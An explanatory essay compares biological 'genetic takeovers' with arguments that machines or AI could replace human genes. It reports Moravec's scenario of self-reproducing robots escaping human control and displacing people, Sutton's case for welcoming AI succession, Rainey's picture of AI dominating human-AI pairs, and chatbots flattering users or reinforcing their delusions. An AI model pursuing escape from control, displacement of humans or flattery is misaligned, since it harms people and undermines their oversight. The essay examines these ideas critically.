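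The experiment ran for about 1,000 generations, according to Softpedia (2011), and lasted five months, according to the science writer Zimmer (2011) in *Last year*. That is one generation every three to four hours. By the end, chlorouracil had replaced 90 percent of the thymine in the bacteria's DNA. Some thymine was still entering the DNA through a previously unknown pathway. After the team shut this pathway down, only 1.5 percent of the thymine remained, and the bacteria still grew well.

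The change strained the cells, which became long and worm-like before recovering their usual short shape. CEA reports between 120 and more than 1,500 mutations per genome, depending on the lineage, but very few genes had mutated in every lineage. Many of the mutations may have been side effects, because chlorouracil probably sometimes pairs with the wrong letter and some of the bacteria's repair genes seem to have stopped working.

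At first the bacteria no longer needed the old letter, thymine, but Chemistry World reports that they used it again whenever it was available. CEA describes later mutants that needed chlorouracil and grew poorly on thymine, which is a step towards making the change irreversible. But *In vivo, in vitro and in silico* notes that there is little data on how stable the altered bacteria are.

The experiment shows that a cell can survive the almost complete replacement of one component of its genetic material within months. A switch from RNA to DNA is a much larger change. In the experiment, three of the four letters and the whole backbone stayed the same, and the bacteria's enzymes could copy the new letter. The change from uracil to thymine in early DNA is a closer natural parallel because it also affected a single letter. Even that change needed more than an enzyme to make thymine. *The Possible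 Crystallization Process in the Origin of Bacteria, Archaea, Viruses* explains that cells also had to destroy stray uracil building blocks and cut out any uracil that still got into the DNA.

The bacteria can't make chlorouracil, so DNA that contains it would disappear if chemists stopped supplying the ingredient. *Synthetic Life with Alternative Nucleic Acids as Genetic Materials* describes how Peter Schultz's group later engineered *E. coli* to make a different thymine substitute on its own, using a method borrowed from a virus. But this substitute replaced only about 75 percent of the thymine.

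Mutzel and Marlière's team also controlled the pace. Withdrawing thymine faster might have killed the bacteria, and withdrawing it more slowly could have made the replacement last for years. Chlorouracil spread because the experimenters made thymine scarce. It had no natural advantage over thymine, and the bacteria went back to thymine when they could.

### Measured and inferred times

| Duration | RNA to DNA | Chloroplast genes to the nucleus | Thymine to chlorouracil |
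|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a newcomer | Inferred: at most a few hundred million years if LUCA had DNA | Measured for DNA that moves in tobacco pollen; unknown for genes that work on arrival | None, because chemists supplied chlorouracil |
| Overlap | Continues if RNA viruses count | Inferred: about a billion years or more, and still going on | Measured: at least five months |
| Sweep | Unknown | Unknown for any single gene; most transfers probably happened early | Measured: about five months to reach 90 percent |
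| Loss of the incumbent | Partial: RNA is no longer the genome of cells but still helps to make proteins | Unfinished: about 100 protein-coding genes remain | Measured: 1.5 percent of the thymine remained after the team blocked its last known source |

No existing evidence can show whether the switch to DNA was gradual or abrupt. The chloroplast genome shrank gradually overall, although it probably shrank quickly at first. Only the change to chlorouracil has been shown to be quick.

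We can't predict the speed of another replacement from these cases. How long a sweep takes depends on the newcomer's advantage and generation time, and both vary enormously. The record is also biased towards newcomers that succeeded, because one that died out four billion years ago would have left no trace. Only one sweep in the table has been timed, and the experimenters controlled its speed.

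## Who applied the idea to machines, and what did they claim?

Dawkins suggested in 1986 that computers might play a part in a second genetic takeover, and soon afterwards Moravec argued that one was already under way. Later writers have mostly kept this model but disagree about what is replacing our genes. Moravec and Sutton also said that people should welcome the change.

### A robotic Cairns-Smith

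Dawkins introduced memes as "new replicators" at the end of *The Selfish Gene* (1976), six years before Cairns-Smith's book on takeover. He combined the two ideas in chapter 6 of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), after explaining the clay theory. In his account, genes built bodies, some bodies evolved brains, and brains began to pass on memes. Because culture evolves many orders of magnitude faster than DNA, he thought memes could conceivably leave DNA far behind. If they did, he was sure computers would lead the way.

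He then imagined intelligent computers in the far future wondering about their own origins. One of them, a robotic Cairns-Smith, writes a book called *Electronic Takeover*. The robot rediscovers the argument from the arch, realises that computers could not have arisen without an earlier process of selection, and works out that they displaced DNA as the replicator. It might even guess that DNA had itself displaced silicate crystals, and see a kind of justice in life's return to silicon.

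Dawkins called this science fiction and went back to the chapter's main subject, how much luck a theory of life's origin may assume. He gave no date and did not explain how computers would come to manage without people. The return to silicon is only a poetic touch, because a clay gene would have been a pattern of defects in one crystal, whereas a computer file can move to a disk or a sheet of paper and back. It matters more that memes can pass from one computer to another without going through a brain.

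### Moravec's argument

Moravec presented his version in a paper called *Human Culture: A Genetic Takeover Underway* at a workshop on artificial life in Los Alamos in September 1987. The paper appeared in print in 1989, shortly after his book *Mind Children* (1988). Tyler, in *Memetic Takeover*, credits Moravec with first raising the idea that human culture would bring about a takeover, although Dawkins had published the idea in 1986. Moravec added an account of the takeover's stages and a test for when it is complete.

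In *Mind Children*, Moravec starts from the claim that genes defined our distant ancestors almost completely, whereas we also rely on a vast store of information outside our genes, in nervous systems, libraries and computers. Movable type and later inventions have sped up the flow of this information, and therefore cultural evolution.

More recent work partly supports this step. The University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes* describes a paper in which Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argue that culture is overtaking genes as the main force in human evolution because it solves problems much faster. They don't think the shift is complete, but McCall reports in Discover that they speculate genes will eventually become "secondary structures" that hold the blueprints for human bodies while culture governs what happens to them. Genes would then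 have a smaller role, somewhat like RNA's, and people would still carry the culture.

Moravec accepted that culture "still depends utterly on biological human beings", but he argued that machines, themselves a product of culture, were doing more each year of the work of maintaining it and helping it grow. He thought that nearly every essential human function, physical or mental, would soon have an artificial counterpart, and that intelligent robots would combine them. In his account, once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves without help, "the new genetic takeover will be complete". Culture will then pass directly from one generation of machines to the next, and human DNA will be "out of a job".

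In the terms used for genetic materials, DNA is the incumbent and culture is the newcomer. The two have already overlapped for a very long time, because people have always inherited both. Moravec considers the takeover complete once machines are autonomous, but autonomy would lead to displacement only if machines and people competed for something and the machines won.

The comparison with Cairns-Smith is also looser than Moravec's wording suggests. In the clay theory, organic genes took over the clay's functions inside the same organisms. Machines would do the work of human bodies, but culture isn't learning to build those bodies in place of DNA. A separate lineage would therefore replace ours, even though it began as something we made.

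### Competition, first on Earth and then off it

Moravec's argument depends on an economic premise. A reader's review of *Mind Children* says the book claims that advancing technology and economic competition will inevitably lead, within decades, to machines far more intelligent than people. On this account, people can be replaced without anyone wanting it, because a company that pays people for work that machines do more cheaply will lose business to a company that uses the machines.

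Moravec described the process in more detail in Charles Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for Wired. In his scenario, institutions buy cleaning robots because they cost less than cleaners, and households later do the same. Companies automate from the bottom up, starting with assembly lines and moving on to bookkeeping, product design, planning and finally management. By around 2040, robots do every job at least as well as people. A tax on the automated companies funds a pension for everyone from birth.

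Platt asked whether companies programmed to compete would cheat on their taxes and look for loopholes in the law. Moravec agreed that the arrangement "is unstable". He suggested that law-abiding companies could suppress rogue ones, and that antitrust rules built into the programming could force dangerously large companies to split up. He thought writing such laws would be the most important thing humanity ever does.

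In Moravec's scenario, people lose control of their machines in space. Companies move some operations to the asteroid belt, where energy and minerals are plentiful and there are no rules on pollution or safety. A small colony of robots can build everything it needs there, including copies of itself. Then a parent company goes bankrupt and leaves its research division unsupervised. Moravec called the result "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". These machines compete for matter and sunlight, evolve much faster than the supervised machines on Earth, and eventually want the planet too. He expected the takeover of Earth to be "swift and painless" because people would not understand what was happening to them.

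In Moravec's account, the overlap is long and gradual but ends abruptly when people stop choosing which machines get copied. On Earth, owners and customers buy the robots that serve them best. Among machines abandoned in space, those that gather material and energy fastest leave the most copies, whether or not they are useful to people. Moravec's argument doesn't require this to happen in space, but it does require some machines to escape human control. If people always kept the power to choose machines and switch them off, competition would keep favouring machines that suited them.

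### How Moravec's dates turned out

Moravec (2004) explains in *Robot Predictions Evolution* how he arrived at his forecasts. In the early 1970s his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, believed that existing computers were powerful enough for human-level intelligence and that only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec thought the computers were far too slow. He first estimated the computing power needed by comparing switching in the brain with switching in circuits. In the mid-1980s he started instead from the retina, whose function researchers understood fairly well. He calculated that a computer would need a billion operations per second to match the retina's detection of edges and motion, and scaled this up to the whole brain by number of neurons. Because neurons in the brain tend to be larger than those in the retina, he switched in the 1990s to scaling by volume, which raised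 the estimate tenfold.

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | When he expected to have them |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, with a programme on the scale of Apollo |
| Late 1970s | About 1 trillion | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10 trillion | By 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| Late 1990s | 100 trillion | By about 2030, in a $1,000 personal computer |

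The first two forecasts depended on large research programmes that never happened. The mid-1980s forecast proved quite accurate. In 2004 a university needed 1,100 Macintosh computers and about $6 million to reach 10 trillion operations per second, but by 2017 a graphics card costing less than $1,000 could do it.

His forecasts for robots did much worse. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), Moravec expected general-purpose robots with the brainpower of reptiles between 2000 and 2010. Robots that learned like mammals would follow by 2020 and might become the largest industry on Earth. Robots that could model the world as primates do would arrive by 2030, and robots that could reason like people by 2040. In the interview with Platt, he said the robots of around 2010 would be able to repair cars, clean bathrooms and work in factories. No such all-purpose machine was on sale by then, and robotics was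 far from being the world's largest industry in 2020. His simpler prediction in *Robots* (2000), that small robot vacuum cleaners would arrive by around 2005, came true slightly early.

He also got the order of progress wrong. He knew that reasoning was easier for machines than seeing and moving, but he expected a robot to understand ordinary language only in the 2030s, after it had learned to simulate the physical world. Chatbots without bodies could hold fluent conversations by the early 2020s. The order affects his test for a complete takeover, because machines that maintain and reproduce themselves need to mine, build and repair things. The delay in robots also suggests that McCarthy was partly right, since the computing power arrived roughly on time but was not enough.

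This weakens the claim that we can use trends in computing power to predict when a takeover will happen. It doesn't refute the argument itself, which does not depend on a particular date.

### What is the newcomer?

Doyne Farmer, a physicist at Los Alamos, and Alletta Belin, who worked at a law firm, expected the newcomer to be a new class of organism (*Artificial Life*, 1990). They thought that within 50 to 100 years (about 2040 to 2090) there would probably be organisms that people had designed but that reproduced and evolved into something else. These might be robots, patterns inside a computer or even carbon-based creatures.

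Farmer and Belin expected such organisms to evolve extremely fast because their reproduction would be at least partly under conscious control. A machine that learned something useful could build it into its offspring, whereas a blacksmith's children do not inherit his strong arms. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian, after the French naturalist who proposed it.

They described computer viruses as already partway to being alive. They listed eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description and the ability to evolve. In 1990, a virus on a floppy disk had most of them. It copied itself, contained its own description and used its host's energy much as a biological virus does. But it did not evolve usefully by itself, because random changes to the program almost always broke it. Improvements still came from human programmers.

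Farmer and Belin's prediction could come true without a genetic takeover, because the new organisms could join existing ones without displacing them. Whether any humans lost out would depend on what the new organisms competed for.

Tyler treats the meme as the new replicator and machines as its latest means of copying. He describes human history as the removal of one limit on copying after another. Larger brains could hold more memes, and farming fed more people, which meant more brains. Writing made copies more accurate, and printing made them faster. At each stage, the people who helped memes spread benefited. Many memes still can't be copied without a person's consent. Computer viruses get around this limit as parasites, but Tyler expects superintelligent machines to copy memes with society's full approval.

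Parts of this history are guesswork, especially the claim that memes for language, music and fashion were probably the main cause of five million years of brain growth. Tyler's comparison with transport is more useful. He thinks people working with computers are at the stage of the horse and cart, which was half animal and half machine. The later vehicle did not descend from the horse. He also points out that human genes could prosper during a takeover if they helped memes spread, just as a walker can keep climbing a path on a sinking island. A growing human population therefore doesn't rule out a takeover already under way.

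In her 2010 essay *The Third Replicator*, the psychologist Susan Blackmore counts digital information as a third replicator, after genes and memes. In her view, memes are what people copy from one another, and a new replicator appears when machines do the copying, varying and selecting. So a photocopied letter is still a meme, because a person wrote it and chose to copy it. A program that machines rewrote, tested and distributed among themselves would be a third replicator. Blackmore thought that machines already did most of the copying and people still did most of the varying and selecting, but that this was changing quickly.

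Blackmore's test is easier to apply than Tyler's because it has three parts that researchers can check separately. It is also less demanding than Moravec's, because a third replicator could exist long before it was autonomous. Machines could copy, vary and select software in a data centre that still needed people to repair the cooling system and build the next chips.

J.-F. Gariépy's *The Revolutionary Phenotype* (2018) treats DNA's displacement of RNA as a warning that gene editing will lead to machines ruling over people. A critical blog post, *Debunking The Revolutionary Phenotype*, replies that DNA spread by ordinary mutation and selection, and that a storage medium has no interests to serve. The post is right to object to the language of interests, but this does not show that a new replicator would be harmless to people. The same post accepts that memes can evolve to harm the people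 who carry them, as tapeworms do.

How much of what people have made would outlast them depends on which of these newcomers is the right one. If it is human culture in a new carrier, a good deal might survive. If it is a new kind of organism, or software that machines vary and select for themselves, it might keep nothing from humans except its starting point.

### Sutton's designers

In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, Sutton argued that people should prepare for succession and not fear it. He told Patel in 2025 that he expects design to replace replication, in which case no new replicator would take over. He distinguishes the two by understanding. People and other animals can make copies of themselves without understanding how they work, whereas AI makers would understand their systems well enough to alter them deliberately.

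The two models explain the successors' traits differently. Among replicators, a trait spreads if it helps its carrier make more copies, however unpleasant the trait is. A designer can aim for other traits, such as honesty, even if they make the product slightly less popular. Under Sutton's model, the successors' character therefore depends largely on who designs them and what those designers want.

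The models also fail in different circumstances. Sutton's step from intelligence to power would fail if people kept control of electricity and chip factories, however intelligent their machines became. Moravec's economic argument would hold even if machines weren't generally more intelligent than people, as long as they did each job more cheaply and then escaped human choice.

In practice, designers also compete. If several companies design AI systems and customers copy only the most profitable ones, selection acts on the designs, and a company that insists on a costly virtue may go out of business. Moravec combined the two models. At the end of *Mind Children* he borrows Dawkins's image of evolution as a blind watchmaker and says people now have "partial sight" and can guide the watchmaker's hand. But in the scenario he described to Platt, no one guides the machines abandoned in space.

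### Should people welcome it?

Moravec wrote cheerfully about a world in which cultural change has "swept away" the human race, mainly because he thought the machines would be our descendants. In *Robot* (1999), he calls them "children of our minds" because they would grow from us, learn our skills and share our goals and values. He told Platt that they would no more make us extinct than a new generation of children makes its parents extinct.

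He had other reasons too. People die when they have only begun to understand things, and most of what they have learned dies with them. The Earth will eventually face an ice age, a disease or a large meteor that humans as they are now can't survive. He found the prospect of thousands more years of the "same old human soap opera" dull. And he believed that future machines would be interested enough in their origins to recreate past people in simulations.

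These reasons support different conclusions. The danger from meteors is a reason to have some descendants who can live away from Earth, but those descendants could exist alongside people. The loss of knowledge at death is a reason to extend human lives or preserve minds. Only the argument from descent is meant to show that nothing important is lost when machines displace people.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT and a prominent critic of his own field, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. The mathematician Roger Penrose twice described Moravec's ideas as "horrific". Platt reports both remarks but not the reasoning behind Weizenbaum's. Weizenbaum had fled Nazi Germany as a boy, and his comparison makes most sense as an objection to treating living people as a stage that something superior is entitled to replace. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's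 intentions, since he wanted people to be rich, comfortable and free to join the machines. But talk of descendants does leave out the fact that a being can be admirable without having any right to take another's place.

The comparison with children is weak for a similar reason. Parents die whether or not they have children, and their children do not normally displace them. In Moravec's scenario, the machines displace people who would otherwise have lived, along with the human children they would have had.

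Machines descended from humans also wouldn't necessarily share our values. Moravec expected the first robots to imitate human goals, because people would train them. But he then described robots competing for resources in space over many generations, with selection acting on their goals as well as their abilities. An interest in human history might survive, or it might disappear because it used energy. In the clay theory, no trace of the mineral genes survives in modern cells. If machine succession followed that example closely, we would have little reason to expect our values to last.

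An earlier replacement also doesn't show that the next one would be good. If DNA displaced RNA, it did so because organisms with DNA left more descendants. We may be glad of the result, but we are among those descendants. RNA molecules had no wishes or experiences, so the change harmed nobody, but people have both and could be harmed if they were replaced. A past replacement can't show that the next one would be bad, either.

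Defenders of succession can accept this and make a better case without the precedent. Most of what people value in humanity's future, such as knowledge, friendship and art, does not obviously require DNA, and much of it already passes between generations through culture. Human descendants will change too. Someone from ten thousand years ago might find our lives and values very strange, yet few of us think that person should have tried to prevent us. If machines had rich experiences and cared about much of what we care about, it would be hard to explain why what they are made of should make them count for less. Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by.

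This case depends on two conditions. First, the machines would need to have experiences, because otherwise nobody would be there to enjoy what their civilisation achieved. Moravec avoided this problem by asking how anyone could prove that a robot wasn't conscious if it acted conscious and said it was. The difficulty of disproving the robot's claim is not evidence that the claim is true, and a great deal would depend on whether it is. Second, the machines would need to have kept the values that make them worth calling descendants, and competition alone wouldn't ensure that.

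Even successors who met both conditions could take over in a way that wronged the people they replaced. Moravec thought the free market would ensure consent, because nobody would have to buy a robot. But people can buy robots voluntarily without agreeing to be replaced, and those who never buy one would be displaced with everyone else. When Platt asked about people who don't want this kind of progress, Moravec answered that "they'll get used to it".

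## When do new replicators fail to take over?

A list of past takeovers includes only the new replicators that succeeded. Others may have died out, stayed rare or never left the organisms that produced them. Suppose a thousand new replicators arise and three displace the incumbent. Someone who studies only those three can learn how a takeover works, but not that only 0.3 percent of new replicators succeed.

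We can't calculate a success rate for new replicators because we can't reliably reconstruct the missing cases. Newcomers that died out early usually left no trace, and a complete takeover can erase the incumbent, which makes takeovers look rarer than they are. The number of failures also depends on whether we count single molecules or whole families of them. Some failures, however, left enough evidence to show what stopped them.

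### Transposable elements

Transposable elements are stretches of DNA that can move or copy themselves to other places in the same genome. According to *Interplay between RNA interference and transposable elements in mammals*, they make up almost 50 percent of human DNA, while the sequences that encode genes make up 2 percent.

The LINE-1 (L1) family copies itself through RNA. The cell makes RNA from an intact L1 and proteins from that RNA. One of these proteins cuts the cell's DNA and copies the RNA back into DNA at the cut. The original L1 stays in place, and the genome gains another copy.

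According to *Emerging Functions of the Repeat Genome in Nuclear Structure*, the human genome contains about 560,000 L1 sequences, which make up some 17 percent of it, but only 80 to 100 of them (roughly one in 6,000) can still copy themselves. About 7,000 have an intact promoter, the control sequence where the cell starts making RNA. *Active Human Transposable Elements* attributes about 80 percent of new insertions to between three and nine "hot" L1s per genome. DNA transposons, another large group, have no active members left in humans, according to *Intragenic L1 Insertion*.

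Damage causes much of this inactivity. Copying from RNA into DNA often stops early, so many new L1s lack their first part, including the promoter. Mutations disable others, and sometimes another element inserts itself into an L1.

Cells also silence elements that might still work. They attach methyl groups to an element's promoter, which usually prevents the cell from copying the element into RNA. Proteins called KRAB zinc fingers bind to particular elements and attract a partner protein, KAP1, which brings in enzymes that pack the surrounding DNA too tightly for the cell to read. If the cell still makes RNA from an element, short RNAs with a matching sequence can guide other proteins to destroy it, a process called RNA interference.

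These defences are imperfect. *Structure and functional mapping of the KRAB‐KAP1 repressor complex* reports that 2 to 5 percent of newborn children have a new LINE insertion. But this growth is very slow. At the higher rate, a line of descent would need more than ten million generations to gain another 560,000 copies, even if it never lost any. This leaves plenty of time for selection to favour people whose cells silence the harmful insertions.

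L1 also depends on its host surviving to reproduce, because it passes to the next generation only inside an egg or a sperm. A new L1 copy that kills its carrier in childhood disappears with the carrier.

Even if cells did not silence it, L1 could not make the other genes redundant. It encodes proteins that copy it, but none that digest food or build a heart. An element can therefore far outnumber the genes around it and still depend on them completely, so its share of the total is a poor measure of how far a takeover has gone.

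Hosts have also put some elements to use. For example, a protein that fuses cells together in the human placenta comes from a virus that inserted itself into our ancestors' DNA. That piece of the virus survives because it now helps the host.

### Transmissible cancers

An ordinary cancer is a lineage of cells that escapes the body's controls, multiplies, and dies with the body. A few cancers have outlived the animals in which they began, because living cancer cells pass from one animal to another. Dogs spread one mainly by mating, and Tasmanian devils spread theirs by biting one another. Clams, mussels and their relatives probably catch theirs from cancer cells in seawater. The dog tumour descends from the cells of a single animal that lived thousands of years ago, not from the sick dog's own cells.

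In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey (2026) treats these cancers as the clearest case of a lineage that arose inside an organism and became an independent evolving population. They accumulate mutations and undergo natural selection over many generations.

None of these transmissible cancers has replaced its hosts. The one in Tasmanian devils has done the most damage. Biologists first recorded it in 1996, and it has since killed most of the devils in many areas. But the tumour needs a living devil for food and oxygen, so if it killed every devil it would die out too, much as a newcomer in the dependence model dies out when it drives the incumbent's numbers too low.

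This dependence protects hosts less if a parasite can live on several species. *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* (2015), a page of blog posts about cultural evolution, cites evidence that avian malaria and birdpox wiped out many of Hawaii's native birds in the late nineteenth century. Some bivalve cancers have also spread from one species to another, so they might survive the loss of one host species.

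Transposable elements and cancers use the same genetic material as their hosts, DNA, so neither could have brought about a genetic takeover in the strict sense. They are still useful cases because a takeover also requires something that began inside an organism to start multiplying in its own right.

### What separates confinement from escape?

In Rainey's comparison, something new that arises within a lineage usually remains part of the system that made it. A duplicated gene can change how a cell works, and a language can change how a society lives, without either becoming a separate evolving population. But a product can also escape and evolve separately, as transmissible cancers do.

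A new replicator can also become part of how its makers reproduce. Rainey describes experiments with microbes in which mutant cells exploited simple groups of other cells. Under some conditions, these mutants came to found new groups, a little like an animal's eggs or sperm, and so became part of the groups' life cycle. He calls a change of this kind an "autogenic transition", in which a lineage produces a component and then reproduces together with it as a new kind of individual.

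Comparing L1 with the cancers suggests that how copies travel matters more than how fast they multiply. L1 can reach new hosts only through eggs and sperm, so its success is tied to its host's. An ordinary tumour multiplies much faster and evades many of the body's controls, but it can't spread to another host. A transmissible cancer can, without going through eggs and sperm, so it can keep spreading even while it shortens its hosts' lives.

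A separate route of transmission is enough for a replicator to escape but not to take over. Transmissible cancers lack autonomy and do none of the work that keeps their hosts alive. A newcomer that could do that work, or no longer needed it done, would be better placed to take over.

The incumbent may lose control even if it integrates with the new replicator. Rainey imagines institutions that give every child an AI system derived from the ones its parents used. People and AI would then reproduce as pairs, and selection could act on the pairs. He thinks the AI might be better placed than the human to coordinate the pair, and people could end up like mitochondria, which are essential to the cell but came under the control of its nucleus. Having made the AI would not protect humans from this. Rainey calls this analysis speculative, and the children's inherited AI is a thought experiment about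 what integration would require.

### The case for a leash on culture

The most serious argument against a takeover by culture also relies on hosts that evolve defences. In 2014, El Mouden, André and colleagues, in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour*, studied genetic and cultural change with the same piece of mathematics, the Price equation. It splits the change in any trait from one generation to the next into two parts:

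w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is the value of the trait in one parent, and w is that parent's fitness, meaning its number of offspring. A bar means an average over all parents, so w̄ is average fitness. Δz̄ is the change in the trait's average from parents to offspring. The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures change due to selection, and is positive if parents with more of the trait have more offspring. Δz is the average trait value of a parent's offspring minus the parent's own value. E(w Δz) multiplies this difference by the parent's number of offspring, then averages the result across parents. It measures change during transmission.

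For example, suppose half of the adults in a population accept a norm of having small families and half reject it. Let z be 1 for those who reject it and 0 for those who accept it. Each child has a single parent, and rejecters have three children each while accepters have one. Average fitness is 2, and the covariance between fitness and z is 0.5. If every child accepts or rejects the norm as its parent did, the transmission part is zero. Δz̄ is then 0.5 divided by 2, or 0.25, so rejecters go from 50 to 75 percent of the population.

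If one in three of the rejecters' children picks up the norm from teachers or friends, the transmission part becomes −0.5. This exactly cancels the selection part, so rejecters remain at 50 percent. The norm survives because rejecters' children keep adopting it, even though the people who follow it have a third as many children as rejecters do.

The same equation works for culture if "offspring" means the people someone influences. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (Nettle, 2020) explains how cultural success can then raise or lower genetic fitness. Habits that lead to more surviving children spread if the people who have them also attract more imitators, but cultural selection works against genetic fitness if prestige goes to people who put off having children. *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness* mentions several proposals that selection for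 cultural success can produce biologically harmful traits.

El Mouden and colleagues accept that the two kinds of fitness can differ, but argue that the difference can't grow without limit. People vary in how they learn, and some of this variation is genetic. In the example, children who are hard to convert will have more children of their own. If their resistance is heritable, it will spread, so people will become choosier about what they copy and the norm will convert fewer of them in each generation. El Mouden and colleagues conclude that cultural evolution "cannot become completely autonomous", and endorse an older claim by Charles Lumsden and E. O. Wilson that genes keep culture on a leash.

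L1 is a good precedent for this reasoning because it multiplied at its hosts' expense and the hosts evolved ways to silence it. But the leash doesn't follow from the Price equation alone. It also depends on premises about genetic variation in how people learn and about who copies culture. Nettle calls the equation a tautology because it only restates a change that has already happened and doesn't predict the next generation.

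### Have falling birth rates tested the leash?

Worldwide, women had about five children each in the early 1960s and have a little over two today. Nettle suggests that a conflict between prestige and parenthood could explain the shift to small families. If so, culture has reduced many people's genetic fitness, and genes constrain culture fairly loosely.

The fall in births isn't a clear-cut case. Far more children now survive, so the number of surviving offspring has fallen less than the number of births. Contraception also became widely available, and schooling made each child more expensive. People might have had fewer children for these reasons even if no norm had spread by imitation.

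The argument also predicts a recovery, because people with a heritable inclination to have children in spite of the surrounding culture should become more common. How soon this would be noticeable depends on how many more children they have than others. Suppose 1 percent of people have this inclination, they have 10 percent more children than others, and their children inherit it. With generations of 28 years, they would take about 1,350 years to become half of the population. In the 150 years or so since birth rates began to fall in much of Europe, their share would have grown from 1 percent to about 1.7 percent. If they had twice as many children as others, they would reach half in about 190 years.

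Falling birth rates therefore refute a strict version of the leash, in which culture could never lower genetic fitness by much, but the long-term version is still untested. Even if birth rates recovered, the cause would need careful study, because some religious communities have large families and teach their children to do the same. If such communities came to make up most of the population, one culture would have displaced another, possibly without any genetic change.

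### When the leash would fail

The argument for a leash assumes that culture needs human hosts. If only people can copy a song or a norm, people who resist it slow its spread, and a norm that left no descendants to follow it would disappear. A 2014 post on the same page as *Holocene extinction and memetic takeover* objects that memes may come to reproduce through networked machines, without people.

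If that happened, a more discriminating mind would protect its owner from bad ideas but do little to stop the newcomer. In the dependence model, genetic resistance in humans can reduce *a*, the growth the newcomer gets from each human host, but not *b*, its growth without hosts.

The post also objects that selection for an outcome doesn't guarantee it. Selection presumably worked against the traits that left dodos vulnerable, and dodos died out anyway. This is a fair criticism of any claim that a takeover is impossible, but it does less to undermine the narrower claim that selection will tend to oppose culture that reduces the number of human minds, as long as culture passes only through those minds.

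The leash also works only if genes can respond in time. A new replicator whose numbers doubled every year would grow about 268-million-fold in one human generation of 28 years. In that time, a resistance gene that gave its carriers 10 percent more children would rise from 1 percent of the population to 1.1 percent. It would take about 200 years to double relative to its rivals. Even a gene that doubled its carriers' number of children would need 28 years for each doubling.

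Anything that doubles every year soon runs out of materials, energy or places to spread. The calculation only shows that this growth could end before human genes change noticeably. Genes could make a difference within a generation if many people were already resistant when the new replicator appeared and the others had almost no children. L1, by contrast, copies itself so rarely, and only through human reproduction, that its hosts can evolve fast enough to keep up.

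People don't have to wait for their genes to adapt, however. They can pass a law, warn their children or switch off a machine within days. Such choices are a more plausible defence against a fast new replicator than natural selection is, provided people notice the danger and still control what gets copied.

### Memes in language models

Solé, Seoane and colleagues argue in *Cognition spaces* (2026) that memes have already begun to spread beyond human minds. For most of history, a meme could last only if people found it interesting enough to remember or write down. Large language models can now quickly and cheaply recombine phrases and ideas from human text into new versions. People read the results and repeat some of them, and later models learn from what people write.

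Solé and colleagues compare this with the history of transposable elements. When the genomes of complex cells expanded, limits on genome structure relaxed and the elements multiplied. Some eventually became working parts of the cell. Memes in language models might likewise multiply with less constraint from human interests, and some might gain more influence over how people think. As evidence of the danger, Solé and colleagues cite chatbots that flattered users or reinforced their delusions, and signs that people's language is becoming more uniform.

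They also outline a mathematical model. It treats humans and language models as one population of text producers and follows the share x of each meme. A meme's share rises if its fitness f, meaning how readily it spreads, is above the average. It also changes as memes turn into one another, at rates that depend on how similar they are and how much exposure each kind of text producer has had to them. Exposure E follows

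dE/dt = α(Nx − E)

where N is the total rate at which the population produces text. The constant α determines how quickly old exposure fades, and Solé and colleagues make it larger for humans than for language models. If α were 1 per year for humans and 0.1 for models, and a meme stopped circulating, human exposure would halve in about eight months and model exposure in about seven years. Models could therefore bring back phrases that people had forgotten.

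Solé and colleagues don't test these assumptions with data or simulations. The gradual fading is also a simplification, since a model's stored knowledge generally stays fixed until its developers train it again. More importantly, the user of the equations has to supply the fitness values. The equations can show what happens if some memes spread better than others, but not whether the memes that spread best will be bad for people.

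Language can become more uniform without selection among memes, so uniformity alone doesn't show that memes are competing and winning. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers in each of 20 generations, with every learner imitating five singers from the generation before. Songs became simpler when learners preferred simple ones, but also when learners chose their teachers at random and forgot some of the details. Songs became simpler even when the singers of complex songs attracted the most learners, because forgetting outweighed the preference. The three trends looked almost identical. Language models could likewise make writing more uniform merely by smoothing whatever they pass on.

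The model puts humans and machines into a single population, so it doesn't show what would happen to memes if the humans were gone. Language models can now copy memes too, but people still build the machines, pay for the electricity and decide which models to train. To find out how much memes still depend on human minds, researchers could track particular phrases through a series of models trained only on one another's output and see which phrases last.

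## How far does present AI meet the conditions for a takeover?

Present AI easily meets the first conditions for a genetic takeover, because people find it useful and copy it along with its variations. It is far from meeting the last ones, surviving without people and doing everything people do. The main dispute is about a condition in between, whether people still decide which AI systems multiply.

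### What would the replicator be?

A language model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Any computer can copy a file of weights exactly. A company copies them to every group of servers that runs the model. If the company publishes them, as with "open-weight" models, anyone with enough storage can copy them too.

Because weights are copied exactly, their variation doesn't come from copying errors, as much of the variation in DNA does. Developers produce it deliberately when they fine-tune a finished model by training it a little further, add small sets of extra weights called adapters, or merge the weights of several models. Every later copy carries the change, so weights fit the definition of a replicator. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, accept a proposal to treat adapters,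 fine-tuned versions and merges as genetic material. But whatever a model picks up during a conversation isn't passed on to later copies unless someone saves it.

The size of the replicating unit is less clear. *Darwin's LLMs*, a blog post by bturtel, argues that the unit is a trait or a pattern of weights rather than the whole model. Biologists make a similar distinction between genes and genomes. If developers only fine-tune a model, the whole set of weights passes down more or less intact, like the genome of an asexual organism. If they merge models, the set is broken up and only some of its traits may survive. But a trait such as politeness usually depends on many weights at once, so it is much harder to trace from one model to the next than a gene is from parent to offspring.

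Code is another candidate. Many AI systems are now agents, in which software gives a model its instructions, tools and saved notes, and lets it take actions such as running programs or browsing the web. Rana and Singh describe a system called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory while it works. These changes are text and code, so they are easy to copy into other agents. The agent produces the variation, but developers usually decide which versions to keep.

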